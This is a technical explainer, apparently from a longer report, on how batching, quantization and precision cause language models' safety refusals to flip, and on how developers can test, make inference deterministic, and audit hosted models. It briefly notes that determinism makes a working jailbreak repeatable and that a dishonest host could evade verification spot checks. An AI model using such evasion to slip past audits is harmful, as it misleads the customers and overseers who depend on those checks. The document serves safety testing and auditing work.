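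Even 1,900 prompts may not be enough. If the true rate were 0.05%, a test of that size would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one flip. With one flip, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out 0.16% takes nearly 3,000 prompts. The rule also applies to each category separately, so a set of 1,000 prompts with only 100 about weapons can't rule out a 3% flip rate on weapons prompts.

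Detecting a net change takes a different calculation. For a flip rate *f* and a net change *δ*, a formula based on Kübler and colleagues' analysis gives the number of prompts needed for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 f}{\delta^2}$$

| Labels that change | To detect a net change of 0.5 points | To detect a net change of 1 point |
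|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,100 | 800 |
| 2% | 6,300 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,900 |

At a 1% flip rate, a net change of 0.5 points means three flips to compliance for every one to refusal, the same ratio as in the worked example. A one-sided test would need about 2,500 prompts, compared with 3,100 for a two-sided test. More flips make a given net change harder to detect, because flips in both directions add noise.

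A small test can easily lack the statistical power to detect a real change. The technical report estimates that its batch-size rerun could reliably detect a change of about 3.5 points or more, but only 1.68% of safety labels flipped. Even if every flip had been towards compliance, the change would have been less than half the detectable size.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts whose scores never change across repeated runs. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on about 12,000 knowledge questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. The remaining questions still accounted for 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. Dropping the stable questions therefore does little harm to a test for decline, but the flip rate on the rest overstates the rate for the full set, as with any enriched set.

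### When prompts are reused

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. They aren't when the same prompt runs at several batch sizes, as in Studies A and B, because a boundary prompt may flip at several of those sizes for the same reason.

Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the worked example came from 200 prompts, each compared at five batch sizes. The 12 flips to compliance could come from three prompts that each flipped at four sizes, and the four flips to refusal from a single prompt. The real evidence would then be three prompts flipping to compliance and one to refusal, and counting each prompt once would raise McNemar's *p*-value from 0.077 to 0.625.

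A common approximation shows how much information is lost. If each prompt appears *m* times and results for the same prompt have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* pairs carry about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five batch sizes and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 pairs are worth about 333. Paraphrases of one request cause the same problem.

The easiest solution is to count each prompt once, for example as a flip to compliance if it flipped that way at any batch size. The tester then has to apply the same rule to repeated runs of the original configuration, since more attempts mean more chances to flip. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* keeps all the data and resamples whole questions instead. The computer draws questions at random with replacement, keeps every result for each one drawn, recalculates the net change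 and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of those net changes form a 90% confidence interval.

The same paper cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If the same were true of the worked example, the 90% interval would widen from ±0.66 points to between ±1.1 and ±1.6. The configuration would still pass at 3 points, but the interval would now include zero.

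Sometimes a tester can only disclose that the results aren't independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) uses McNemar's test on 500 pairs of runs per model from 100 tasks. It states that pairs from the same task aren't independent, and also reports how many tasks improved or got worse. A safety test can similarly report how many different prompts produced the flips. The 1,900 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 0.16% must also all be different, so running 380 prompts at five batch sizes wouldn't be enough.

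## Can the variation be removed instead of tested for?

A developer can remove the variation that batching causes by making the server add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The main open-source serving programs offer this as an option, but it usually slows them down a lot. It makes a model's responses repeatable, which simplifies testing but doesn't make the responses safe.

### Fixing the order of addition

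Standard kernels split a long sum among cores or keep it whole, depending on batch size. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same order of addition for every batch, but no single order is fastest for all batch sizes, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues explain in *CoRun* (2026). Always splitting the sum adds needless steps in a large batch, and never splitting it leaves cores idle in a small one.

Thinking Machines fixed the order in all three operations that depend on batch size:

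- **Normalization:** One core adds up all of a token's numbers, whatever the batch size. Small batches leave some cores idle, but they finish quickly anyway.
- **Matrix multiplication:** The kernel uses the same tile size and hardware instruction for every batch and never splits a sum. This cost about 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library in Thinking Machines' test. Gond and colleagues later measured a peak speed 63% lower on a different GPU task.
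- **Attention:** When the kernel splits the earlier tokens among cores, the size of the pieces is fixed instead of their number. A standard kernel that wants four pieces from 1,000 tokens makes four of 250. The invariant kernel cuts every 256 tokens, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and the cuts stay in the same places in any batch.

Servers also process long prompts in chunks, and the chunk boundaries can depend on which other requests are waiting. SGLang, another open-source serving program, moves those boundaries to multiples of the fixed piece size, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains.

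### Study D: turning the flips off

In Study D, Kadadekar tested whether batch-invariant kernels would remove the flips from Study A. The test used 55 candidates, each a prompt whose label had changed for a particular model and batch condition. Kadadekar ran them on one H100 GPU, once with standard vLLM and once with its batch-invariant mode:

| Mode | Candidates | Label flips | Text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
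| Standard | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

Changing one setting removed all the flips, which is strong evidence that batch-dependent kernels caused them on this system. The text changes are a more reliable measure than the label flips, because checking whether two texts are identical requires no scorer. Some of the 22 label flips could be scoring errors, as most of Study A's candidates were. The setting changes several operations at once, so the test can't show which of them was responsible.

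Study D doesn't estimate how often flips happen, because Kadadekar chose prompts that had already flipped. That is why the flip rate in standard mode was 40%, compared with 0.51% in Study A's full set. It also covers only three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with greedy decoding and one version of vLLM. The zero in the second row means that the labels stayed the same, not that the model refused.

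### What it costs in speed

The cost depends heavily on the model, the hardware and the traffic. The newest measurements come from Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, published in November. The table compares deterministic modes, which use batch-invariant kernels, with the same software's standard mode:

| Measured by | Software and model | Cost of the deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
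| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | Modified vLLM, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 61.5% more time |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, one H200 GPU | 34.35% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | vLLM, three large models | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100 GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the delay per token |
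| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM, same models and GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times the delay per token |

LMSYS calculated the 61.5% slowdown from Thinking Machines' timings. Generating 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version (the first attempt took 55). LMSYS's own tests used 256 requests of three different lengths, so its 34.35% average slowdown isn't directly comparable with the 61.5%. That average also covers only two of the three attention kernels LMSYS tested. Runs with the third took 45% to 55% longer.

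Slowdowns were larger in the later tests, probably because those tests used larger models, several GPUs and heavier traffic. A 74% fall in throughput means the same work takes almost four times as much GPU time. The longest delays that Xin and colleagues measured occurred when requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could process them.

Newer methods add much less delay. Detent, which Xin and colleagues built, added only 4% to 17% to the delay per token in the same tests. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the variation arises when the software switches between them to suit the batch. Detent chooses the kernels in advance for a particular kind of traffic. In one test, processing long documents with settings tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings.

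Another approach keeps the standard kernels but fixes the batch shape. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then fills every decoding batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues found that it produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits large offline jobs better than services with little traffic, where most of the batch would be padding. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) pads prompts to fixed widths and ran more than twice as fast as that mode. Its guarantee holds only for one fixed batch size, so it doesn't ensure that a test at batch size 1 matches a service at batch size 32.

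### What vLLM and SGLang support

In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still described the feature as in beta. An operator turns it on with one setting when starting the server. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, some AMD Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs that support the Triton kernel language. The documentation lists the tested models, which include DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b but only a few compressed versions, and says others may work. When a model is split across several GPUs, batch invariance isn't yet guaranteed for some unusual layer sizes, but none of the listed models are affected.

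vLLM and SGLang can also make random sampling repeatable if the user supplies a seed. But Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's responses with a fixed seed changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling (which draws only from the most probable tokens). The responses stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. A service whose customers choose different sampling settings therefore needs to test batches that mix those settings.

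Batch-invariant kernels can't remove the variation if the calculation itself mixes requests. Xin and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit format that uses one scale for the whole batch. A large value in one request then changes the rounding in all the others, so the result depends on what the other requests contain as well as how many there are. Giving each token its own scale, or fixing the scale in advance, avoids this.

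A server's output can vary even when a prompt runs alone. On an H100, Qi and colleagues got different responses to the same prompt at batch size 1 until they turned off the default attention kernel. This is an exception to Thinking Machines' observation that a typical forward pass is repeatable.

A tester should check that a deterministic mode works on the actual server. LMSYS tested SGLang by running the same prompt at different batch sizes, mixing short prompts with long ones, and batching prompts that shared an opening. In 50 trials, SGLang's standard mode produced up to 18 distinct responses to the same input, while its deterministic mode always produced one. Xin and colleagues compared token probabilities bit for bit, which can reveal a difference that hasn't yet changed the text.

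### Generating quickly and verifying afterwards

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, generates text with ordinary kernels and corrects any tokens that batching has changed. An invented response to the padlock question shows the steps:

1. The server processes the prompt in a way that doesn't depend on other requests and produces the first token, "I".
2. It generates the next few tokens in an ordinary batch, using the fast kernels: "can", "help", "you".
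3. It replays these tokens in one forward pass of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. This pass predicts "cannot" after "I".
4. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, adds the verified token and discards the rest. The response now reads "I cannot".
5. It replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the verification pass and continues from there.

If every token matches, the server keeps them all and gains one more from the verification pass. Users see only verified tokens. The verified token isn't necessarily the safer one, and on another prompt the same procedure could replace "cannot" with "can".

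Verification takes fairly little compute because the model checks many tokens in parallel, but the server has to recompute tokens after each mismatch. In tests by Gond and colleagues, the server recomputed 6.8% of tokens when verifying 32 at a time and 46.4% when verifying 256 at a time.

LLM-42's main advantage is that an operator can turn on verification for selected requests. In one test, one of 11 requests needed a repeatable response. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 ran at 911. An operator could use LLM-42 to verify requests that a safety filter has flagged, although the guarantee of repeatability would then cover only those requests.

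LLM-42 is less attractive when every request needs verification. Gond and colleagues still found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their offline tests, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small errors can change which experts the model uses.

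### More precise arithmetic

A developer can also let the order of addition vary but make the rounding errors much smaller by computing in FP32. In the padlock example, neighbouring bfloat16 scores were 0.0625 apart. FP32 has 16 more binary digits of precision, so its values in that range are 65,536 times closer together, and a shift of a few steps would almost never reverse the ranking of two tokens.

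Yuan and colleagues compared FP32 with bfloat16 by running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and GPU count. On MATH500, only 2.2% of responses diverged in FP32, compared with more than 90% in bfloat16. On AIME'24, the standard deviation in accuracy fell from 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 to zero in FP32.

They report that FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Their cheaper version, LayerCast, works in three steps:

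1. Load the weights in FP32.
2. Convert the weights of the model's large matrix multiplications to bfloat16 for storage.
3. As each multiplication comes up, convert its weights back to FP32 and do the calculation at that precision.

LayerCast stores weights in bfloat16 and converts them back to FP32 for the calculation. This prevents the larger rounding errors that calculating in bfloat16 would add, though it doesn't recover digits lost in storage. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged.

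Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out, because two scores can still be close enough for a tiny error to reverse their order. A stable refusal in FP32 also doesn't show that the same refusal will hold in a live service that uses bfloat16.

### Changing the number of GPUs

A model too large for one GPU usually runs on several through tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights among them. For some layers, each GPU computes part of a sum, and the server then adds the parts. Going from two GPUs to four changes how the sum is grouped, even if every GPU uses batch-invariant kernels.

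Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, measured the effect with Qwen3-8B on AIME'24. They ran each problem in 12 configurations, combining three batch sizes with one, two, four or eight GPUs, and used fixed random seeds:

| Kernels | Average number of distinct responses per problem |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.00 |
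| Batch-invariant | 7.87 |
| Batch-invariant with a fixed addition tree | 1 |

The fixed tree always adds numbers in the same pairs. With eight partial results, it computes

$$\big((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)\big)+\big((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8)\big)$$

The rounding is the same whether two GPUs each compute one of the large brackets or four GPUs each compute one of the small ones. On four GPUs, the complete method took 22% to 63% longer than standard inference.

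This matters when a developer tests a model on fewer GPUs than it uses to serve it. Fixing the tree removes the difference due to GPU count, but it doesn't guarantee matching results between different types of GPU, which may use different instructions for the same multiplication.

### Does determinism hide how a model behaves?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic inference gives a misleading picture of a model's safety. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, but a deterministic run shows only one response, so testing can miss a dangerous one that appears once in a hundred samples. They add that a jailbreak that works once on a deterministic system will work every time.

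The objection holds for tests that rely on a single greedy response. Even five clean runs reveal little about a failure that occurs 1% of the time, as the calculations for rare failures showed. But the objection is much weaker against batch invariance. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate random sampling from variation caused by hardware and batching, and testers can still sample randomly after removing that variation. A tester can run a prompt with 300 different seeds on a batch-invariant server, see much of the range of the model's responses, and reproduce any failure from its seed.

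Accidental variation from batching would be a poor way to explore that range anyway, because under greedy decoding it changes only near-ties.

Repeatability helps attackers to some extent, but it also helps the developer, who can reproduce a jailbreak and check whether a repair works. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic runs are valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits. For ordinary use, they prefer "semantic stability", where the wording may vary but the meaning and the safety outcome stay the same. Semantic stability is closer than identical wording to what a safety tester wants.

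### Repeatable does not mean safe

If a batch-invariant server gives instructions for removing the padlock, it will give them at every batch size. Xin and colleagues' maths results show that repeatability is a poor measure of quality. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, standard SGLang changed its final answer on 33 of 1,319 GSM8K problems across three levels of load. The deterministic mode never changed an answer, but both modes scored about 94%.

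Nor do two batch-invariant servers necessarily agree with each other. Detent gave identical text at two levels of load, but its text could differ at a third, where the researchers had tuned it to add numbers in another order. A test result therefore carries over only if the production server uses the same order of addition, along with the same weights, hardware, precision and other settings:

| Test server | Production server | What a greedy refusal in the test means |
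|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant | Batch-invariant, otherwise identical | Production gives the same refusal at any batch size |
| Batch-invariant | Standard | Production may comply if the prompt is close to the boundary |
| Standard | Batch-invariant | Production may always comply, because its fixed order of addition may differ from the one in the test |

The second row shows the easiest mistake to make, because a slow server is acceptable for testing but not for the live service. The results will look stable, but that stability applies only to the test server. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the kernels and batch setting used in production.

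A batch-invariant server can still help developers diagnose flips even if they don't use one in production. After finding a flip under production conditions, the developer can rerun both batch conditions with invariance on. If the flip disappears, batch-dependent arithmetic is the likely cause. If it remains, the developer should look for another difference between the two runs, such as the chat template or a number format that shares one scale across the batch.

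## How should a pre-release check be run, and what does it cost?

A pre-release check compares the configuration in which a model passed its main safety tests with the one customers will use. The developer sets the limits before seeing the results. For a small model on one GPU, the computing takes about an hour. For a large reasoning model, it may cost from a couple of hundred to a few thousand dollars, and paying people to read the changed responses can easily cost more.

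The procedure has eight steps:

1. Record the exact serving configuration.
2. Choose a reference configuration.
3. Compare the compressed model with the original.
4. Test the chosen version across the production range of batch sizes.
5. Vary the other requests in the batch.
6. Review the responses that changed.
7. Apply the limits, then release the model, repair it or restrict its use.
8. Rerun the relevant tests whenever the configuration changes.

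Steps 3 to 5 use both safety prompts and capability controls, to tell safety changes from general ones.

### Recording the configuration

The record should let another engineer rebuild the same server. It needs at least:

- the weights file and its checksum (a short code that changes if the file does)
- the quantization method, the version of the program that did it and any sample text it used
- the serving software, its version and its kernel settings
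- the type and number of GPUs
- the numerical format of the weights, the calculations and the attention cache
- the maximum batch size, and the sizes that requests actually ran in
- the sampling settings, the system prompt and the exact text that reached the model
- any safety filter or routing rule in front of the model

It's easy to record too little about the test setup. *Technical Report 138 v2* gives its vLLM version only as "latest", so a reader can't tell which kernels produced its flips. For Study D, Kadadekar lists vLLM 0.19.1, PyTorch 2.10.0, Triton 3.6.0 and an 80 GB H100, which is enough detail to try repeating the study.

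A developer releasing a compressed model should test the exact file that will ship, because a fresh copy made with what seem to be the same settings may differ. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) tried to regenerate published GGUF files, mostly of Qwen-family models, from their sources. It reproduced the 16-bit versions exactly but not the quantized weights. It recommends storing the quantizer's version and build flags in the file.

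### Choosing what to compare

The natural reference is the configuration in which the developer ran the full safety evaluation, because the check tests whether those results hold in production. That configuration often uses uncompressed weights and processes one request at a time. The production version also has to meet the developer's absolute safety standard, since a model that hardly ever refuses can match its reference perfectly.

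Testing every combination of three numerical formats, four batch sizes, three temperatures and two system prompts requires 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 configurations. Running the 953 prompts that each model answered in Study B in every configuration would produce 68,616 responses for each model, before any repeats.

Changing one setting at a time requires far fewer responses than testing every combination. It takes nine configurations and 8,577 responses, covering the reference, two more formats, three more batch sizes, two more temperatures and one more system prompt. But this plan can miss failures that appear only when settings change together. Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 0.30 on the padlock question. Compression alone cuts the lead by 0.20 and batching alone cuts it by 0.15, so the model still refuses in each test. If the two effects add when combined, the lead becomes −0.05 and the model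 complies.

A more basic gap is that the plan may not test the product's own combination of settings. If the reference is 16-bit, unbatched and greedy with no system prompt, and the product is 4-bit, batched and sampled with a system prompt, none of the nine configurations matches the product. The developer should add the product's configuration as a tenth, which brings the total to 9,530 responses. If it behaves differently from the reference, the nine single changes help to locate the cause.

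There is little evidence on how often such interactions occur. *Technical Report 138 v2* tested three levels of compression with one, four and eight simultaneous requests and found exactly the same safety scores at every load. However, the program it used, Ollama, probably processed the requests one at a time, in which case the experiment didn't test batching. Banterhearts Research Lab lists the combination of batching and quantization as an open question.

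### Why quantization comes first

Steps 3 to 5 follow Kadadekar's order, testing quantization first, then batching on the exact model and kernels that will serve users, and then the composition of the batch. They run in this order because, in Kadadekar's related studies, compression changed safety behaviour far more than batching did, and the composition test showed no overall effect.

*Technical Report 138 v2* shows the difference in size on 55 prompts from AdvBench and the jailbreak set. The table gives the share of safe responses:

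| Model | Q8_0 (about 8 bits) | Q4_K_M (about 4 bits) | Q2_K (nominally 2 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.2% | 96.4% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 100% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.0% | 76.4% | 20.0% |

The drop at 2 bits is much larger than any change batching caused in these models, but between 8 and 4 bits the changes amount to one or two prompts out of 55. There is therefore a strong case for testing quantization first when compression is aggressive, but only a weak one when it is mild. A developer who ships uncompressed weights can go straight to testing batching.

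Choosing the compressed version before testing batching also avoids repeated work. Compression changes every score, so it also changes which prompts are close to the boundary. A batching test on the original weights would have to be rerun once the developer picked a compressed version.

For the batching step, the tester runs the batch sizes that the live service uses in quiet and busy periods. Kadadekar recommends at least one check that separates synchronized requests from true batching. To do this, the tester sends some prompts through the live scheduler and others as a single list, and logs the batch each one ran in. Otherwise the tester may not know which requests shared a batch, as in Study C.

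Batch composition comes last because the evidence that it has an effect is weakest, but all of that evidence comes from dense models. Composition deserves the same attention as batch size on a mixture-of-experts server where requests compete for expert capacity, or on any server that uses one rounding scale for the whole batch.

Kadadekar's order does not cover system prompts or temperature, both of which can change safety results more than batching does. The simplest approach is to hold both at their production values during the batching and composition tests, and to repeat the tests enough times to account for random sampling.

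### Setting limits before the test

A developer who sees the results first will be tempted to choose limits that the model passes. The following set is an example for a general chat service:

| Measurement | Example limit | If the result is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flips to compliance on the most dangerous requests | None | Stop the release and find the cause |
| Fall in refusals of other harmful requests | 90% interval below 1 point | Repair or restrict |
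| Rise in refusals of harmless lookalikes | 90% interval below 2 points | Repair, or revise the system prompt |
| Safety flip rate in either direction | 1% | Investigate |
| Gap between two scorers' refusal rates | 20 points | Fix the scoring first |

The first three limits are illustrative, and a medical or children's service would need tighter ones. The 1% trigger comes from Banterhearts Research Lab, which also reports that rates below 0.5% are typical of the most robust models it tested. Both figures describe what the lab observed in its own small models and don't establish an acceptable rate. They are also hard to apply to a suite with 468 safety prompts, because just five flips exceed 1%.

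The last limit adapts a rule from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, which flags a compressed model when phrase matching and a judge model give refusal rates at least 20 points apart. The paper's main danger threshold is a 10-point fall in refusals, which suits research on severe failures but is much too loose for a release.

Testing against a strict limit requires enough prompts. Study B's suite has only 220 requests for harmful help, so a single change from refusal to compliance gives an interval that reaches about 1.2 points. The model would then fail the 1-point limit because the test was small, whether or not its refusals had weakened.

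### Release, repair or restrict

If every result is within its limit, the developer can release the tested configuration. The pass doesn't cover other configurations, so a model that passed at 8-bit precision would need a separate check at 4-bit precision.

Failure is common among heavily compressed models. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* applied direct safety tests and judge checks to 45 compressed versions and rejected 14:

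| Format | Versions tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M | 16 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 5 |

The easiest repair is often to use a format that compresses the model less. The paper treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level worth considering, and only after review. Other repairs include keeping sensitive parts of the model at 16 bits, retraining the compressed version, or switching on batch-invariant kernels, which reduces speed. Each repair creates a new configuration, so the developer has to go back to step 3.

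An operator can restrict use by offering the compressed version only for low-risk work, such as summarizing a company's own documents, or by sending some requests to a separate, more stable server. Banterhearts Research Lab suggests using the separate server for prompts near the boundary, but the operator would have to recognize those prompts before the model answers, and the lab's evidence that operators can do this is weak. Operators can more easily send whole categories of request there, such as anything a filter marks as dangerous.

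*Technical Report 138 v2* recommends running safety-critical agents one request at a time or validating the exact production batch, and starting general services with batches of four or fewer. The advice for safety-critical agents is reasonable, but the starting size for general services has little support. Flips in Study B were no rarer at batch sizes of 2 and 4 than at 32, and the lab's later report drops the idea of a ceiling.

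### What the computing costs

In *Technical Report 138 v2*, a laptop GPU ran Llama-3.2-1B at 1.82 prompts per second one at a time and 47.5 per second at batch size 32. At those speeds, 953 prompts take about nine minutes one at a time, or 20 seconds in batches. Safety prompts account for roughly four-fifths of the time when prompts are run one at a time, because they take about four times as long as the capability questions.

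The nine-configuration plan would take just under an hour on the same laptop, nearly all of it in the six configurations that run one request at a time. The full grid of 72 would take less than a day, so there is little reason to skip combinations for a model this small. These estimates assume full batches, responses of at most 256 tokens and equal speed in every format, and they exclude the time to load each version.

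Checking a large reasoning model generates far more text. A check might cover six settings: the reference, one compressed version, three batch sizes and the full production combination. Running 953 prompts five times in each setting, to account for random sampling, produces 28,590 responses. At 2,000 tokens each, that is about 57.2 million tokens.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. Prices differ widely between models, so the table also shows an illustrative high price. The other rates are assumptions too:

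| Item | Amount | Assumed rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 57.2 million tokens | $3 per million | $172 |
| The same, for an expensive model | 57.2 million tokens | $25 per million | $1,430 |
| Judging the safety responses | 28.1 million tokens | $3 per million | $84 |
| Human review | 39 hours | $50 per hour | $1,950 |

The judge reads only the 14,040 responses to safety prompts, because software can check multiple-choice answers. A second judge would double that cost.

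Human review is the largest cost unless generation is very expensive. The estimate assumes that each of five settings is compared with the reference five times on 468 safety prompts, which makes 11,700 pairs of answers. If 5% of the pairs have different labels, two people must each read 585 pairs, which takes 39 hours in total at two minutes a pair. Greedy decoding with short answers needs less reading. At Study B's average rates, one greedy run of the same five comparisons would produce about 18 changed labels and 280 changed texts, and it would take two people about 19 hours in total to each read all 280.

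Token prices understate the cost of the reference run because commercial prices are based on servers that handle many requests at once. The laptop in *Technical Report 138 v2* was 26 times slower without batching. If a large model slowed down by the same factor, the unbatched setting alone would cost about $740 instead of $29 at the lower price. A batched reference would avoid the extra cost, but only if the main safety evaluation also used it.

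Running one request at a time also causes delay. At 50 tokens per second, a 2,000-token response takes 40 seconds, so the reference's 4,765 responses would occupy one server for 53 hours. Ten servers could finish in about five hours. The review is harder to speed up, and some steps have to wait for others. The developer has to settle on a format before anyone can start the final batching test.

The same budget pays for only a moderately sensitive test. Ruling out a flip rate of 0.16% would take 1,900 safety prompts, which would roughly quadruple the generation and judging costs for the safety part of the suite.

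### Is the tested system the one that users get?

Test results are of little use if production runs a different configuration. The first check is to compare the configuration record with the settings on the live server. Some hosted services also return a code with each response, such as the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI's API has offered, and this code changes when the provider alters its system. A new code is a good reason to rerun the tests, but the system may also change without one, because the provider decides which changes the code covers.

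DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", checks the output itself. Karvonen and colleagues use the fact that many serving programs sample by adding random noise to each token's logit and choosing the highest total. The same seed gives the same noise, so a trusted copy of the model can work out which token the server should have chosen:

1. Collect the prompt, the served response and the seed.
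2. Run the whole text through the trusted copy in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating it.
3. At each position, find the token with the highest total and subtract the total of the token that the server returned.
4. Average these gaps over many tokens, and compare the result with the range that correctly configured servers produce.

With logits *ℓ*, noise *g* and temperature *T*, the gap at one position is

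$$\delta = (\ell_{\text{best}} + T g_{\text{best}}) - (\ell_{\text{served}} + T g_{\text{served}})$$

The gap is zero if the server returned the expected token, and Karvonen and colleagues found that this happens for more than 98% of tokens on correct servers. Suppose the trusted copy gives "Sorry" a total of 12.3 and "Sure" 12.1 on the padlock question, but the server answered "Sure". The gap is 0.2, so rounding could explain it. A gap of 5 would suggest a different model or a fault.

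Large faults can be detected with few tokens. A 4-bit model had a larger average gap than a correctly served one in more than 99.9% of comparisons using 300 tokens from each. Detecting an 8-bit attention cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was harder to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the trusted results came from several types of hardware. It became detectable once the trusted copy ran on the same hardware and software as the server.

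A second version of the method compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values. It detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but the provider has to record the snapshots while the model generates text.

DiFR can't replace the flip test, because it is designed to tolerate rounding differences. A safety tester wants to find changes from "Sorry" to "Sure", but DiFR counts them as noise. A good DiFR result means that the server is running roughly the expected configuration. It doesn't show whether that configuration refuses harmful requests.

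The method also needs the model's weights. A developer can use it on its own servers, and anyone can use it on an open model, but a customer of a closed model cannot. Spot checks are easy at temperature 0 because they don't need a seed, but a dishonest host could evade them by serving the full model only at that temperature.

### Differences between hosts of the same model

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the temperature-0 version on five companies hosting Llama-3.1-8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and collected about half a million tokens, which would cost a dollar or two per company at the lower price used above. Groq's output was close to that of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt,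 which probably explains much of their difference. A safety result from one host therefore doesn't automatically transfer to another, though these differences don't show that the three hosts' service was worse.

Hosts can also quantize or fine-tune a model, add watermarks or safety layers, alter prompts, use different sampling defaults, or route requests to related models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists these as possible threats to its own measurements but does not establish how common each one is.

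Hidden system prompts may be fairly common. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the number of prompt tokens a host reports with the number the auditor sent. Five of nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, reported extra tokens. All five also failed a statistical test of whether their responses came from the expected model, but a hidden prompt could have caused that result even if the model was unchanged. Counting tokens costs almost nothing and can help distinguish a hidden prompt from a changed model.

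Closed models are harder to check. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, audited 11 platforms that resell model access and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive closed models in the audit. Most endpoints had only one round of testing, so some flags could be mistakes.

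An ordinary benchmark is a poor substitute for these checks. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven routes to hosted models and found that how closely a route followed its reference had little detectable relation to its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Seven routes are too few to rule out a relation, but customers can't take a normal benchmark score as proof of a normal configuration.

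### Faults that evaluations missed

The best-documented failures occurred on a developer's own servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's responses in August and early September. Before deploying changes, the company had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the changes on small groups of users, but none of these steps revealed the bugs.

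One bug appeared only at certain batch sizes. In December 2024, engineers found that the server sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a second fault, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did so depended on the batch size, the model configuration, which operations ran before it, and whether debugging tools were on.

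This was a software error rather than the ordinary rounding described earlier, and Anthropic reports its effect on quality, not on refusals. Still, a test at a single batch size could have missed it, which is a good reason to test across the range of batch sizes used in production even when rounding effects seem too small to matter.

The second bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. At 0.8%, a random sample of 953 test requests would include only about eight misrouted ones, too few to move an average noticeably. The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so a test program could easily have hit the wrong servers every time or never.

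The third was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters. It also switched to an exact but slightly slower method for finding the top tokens, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

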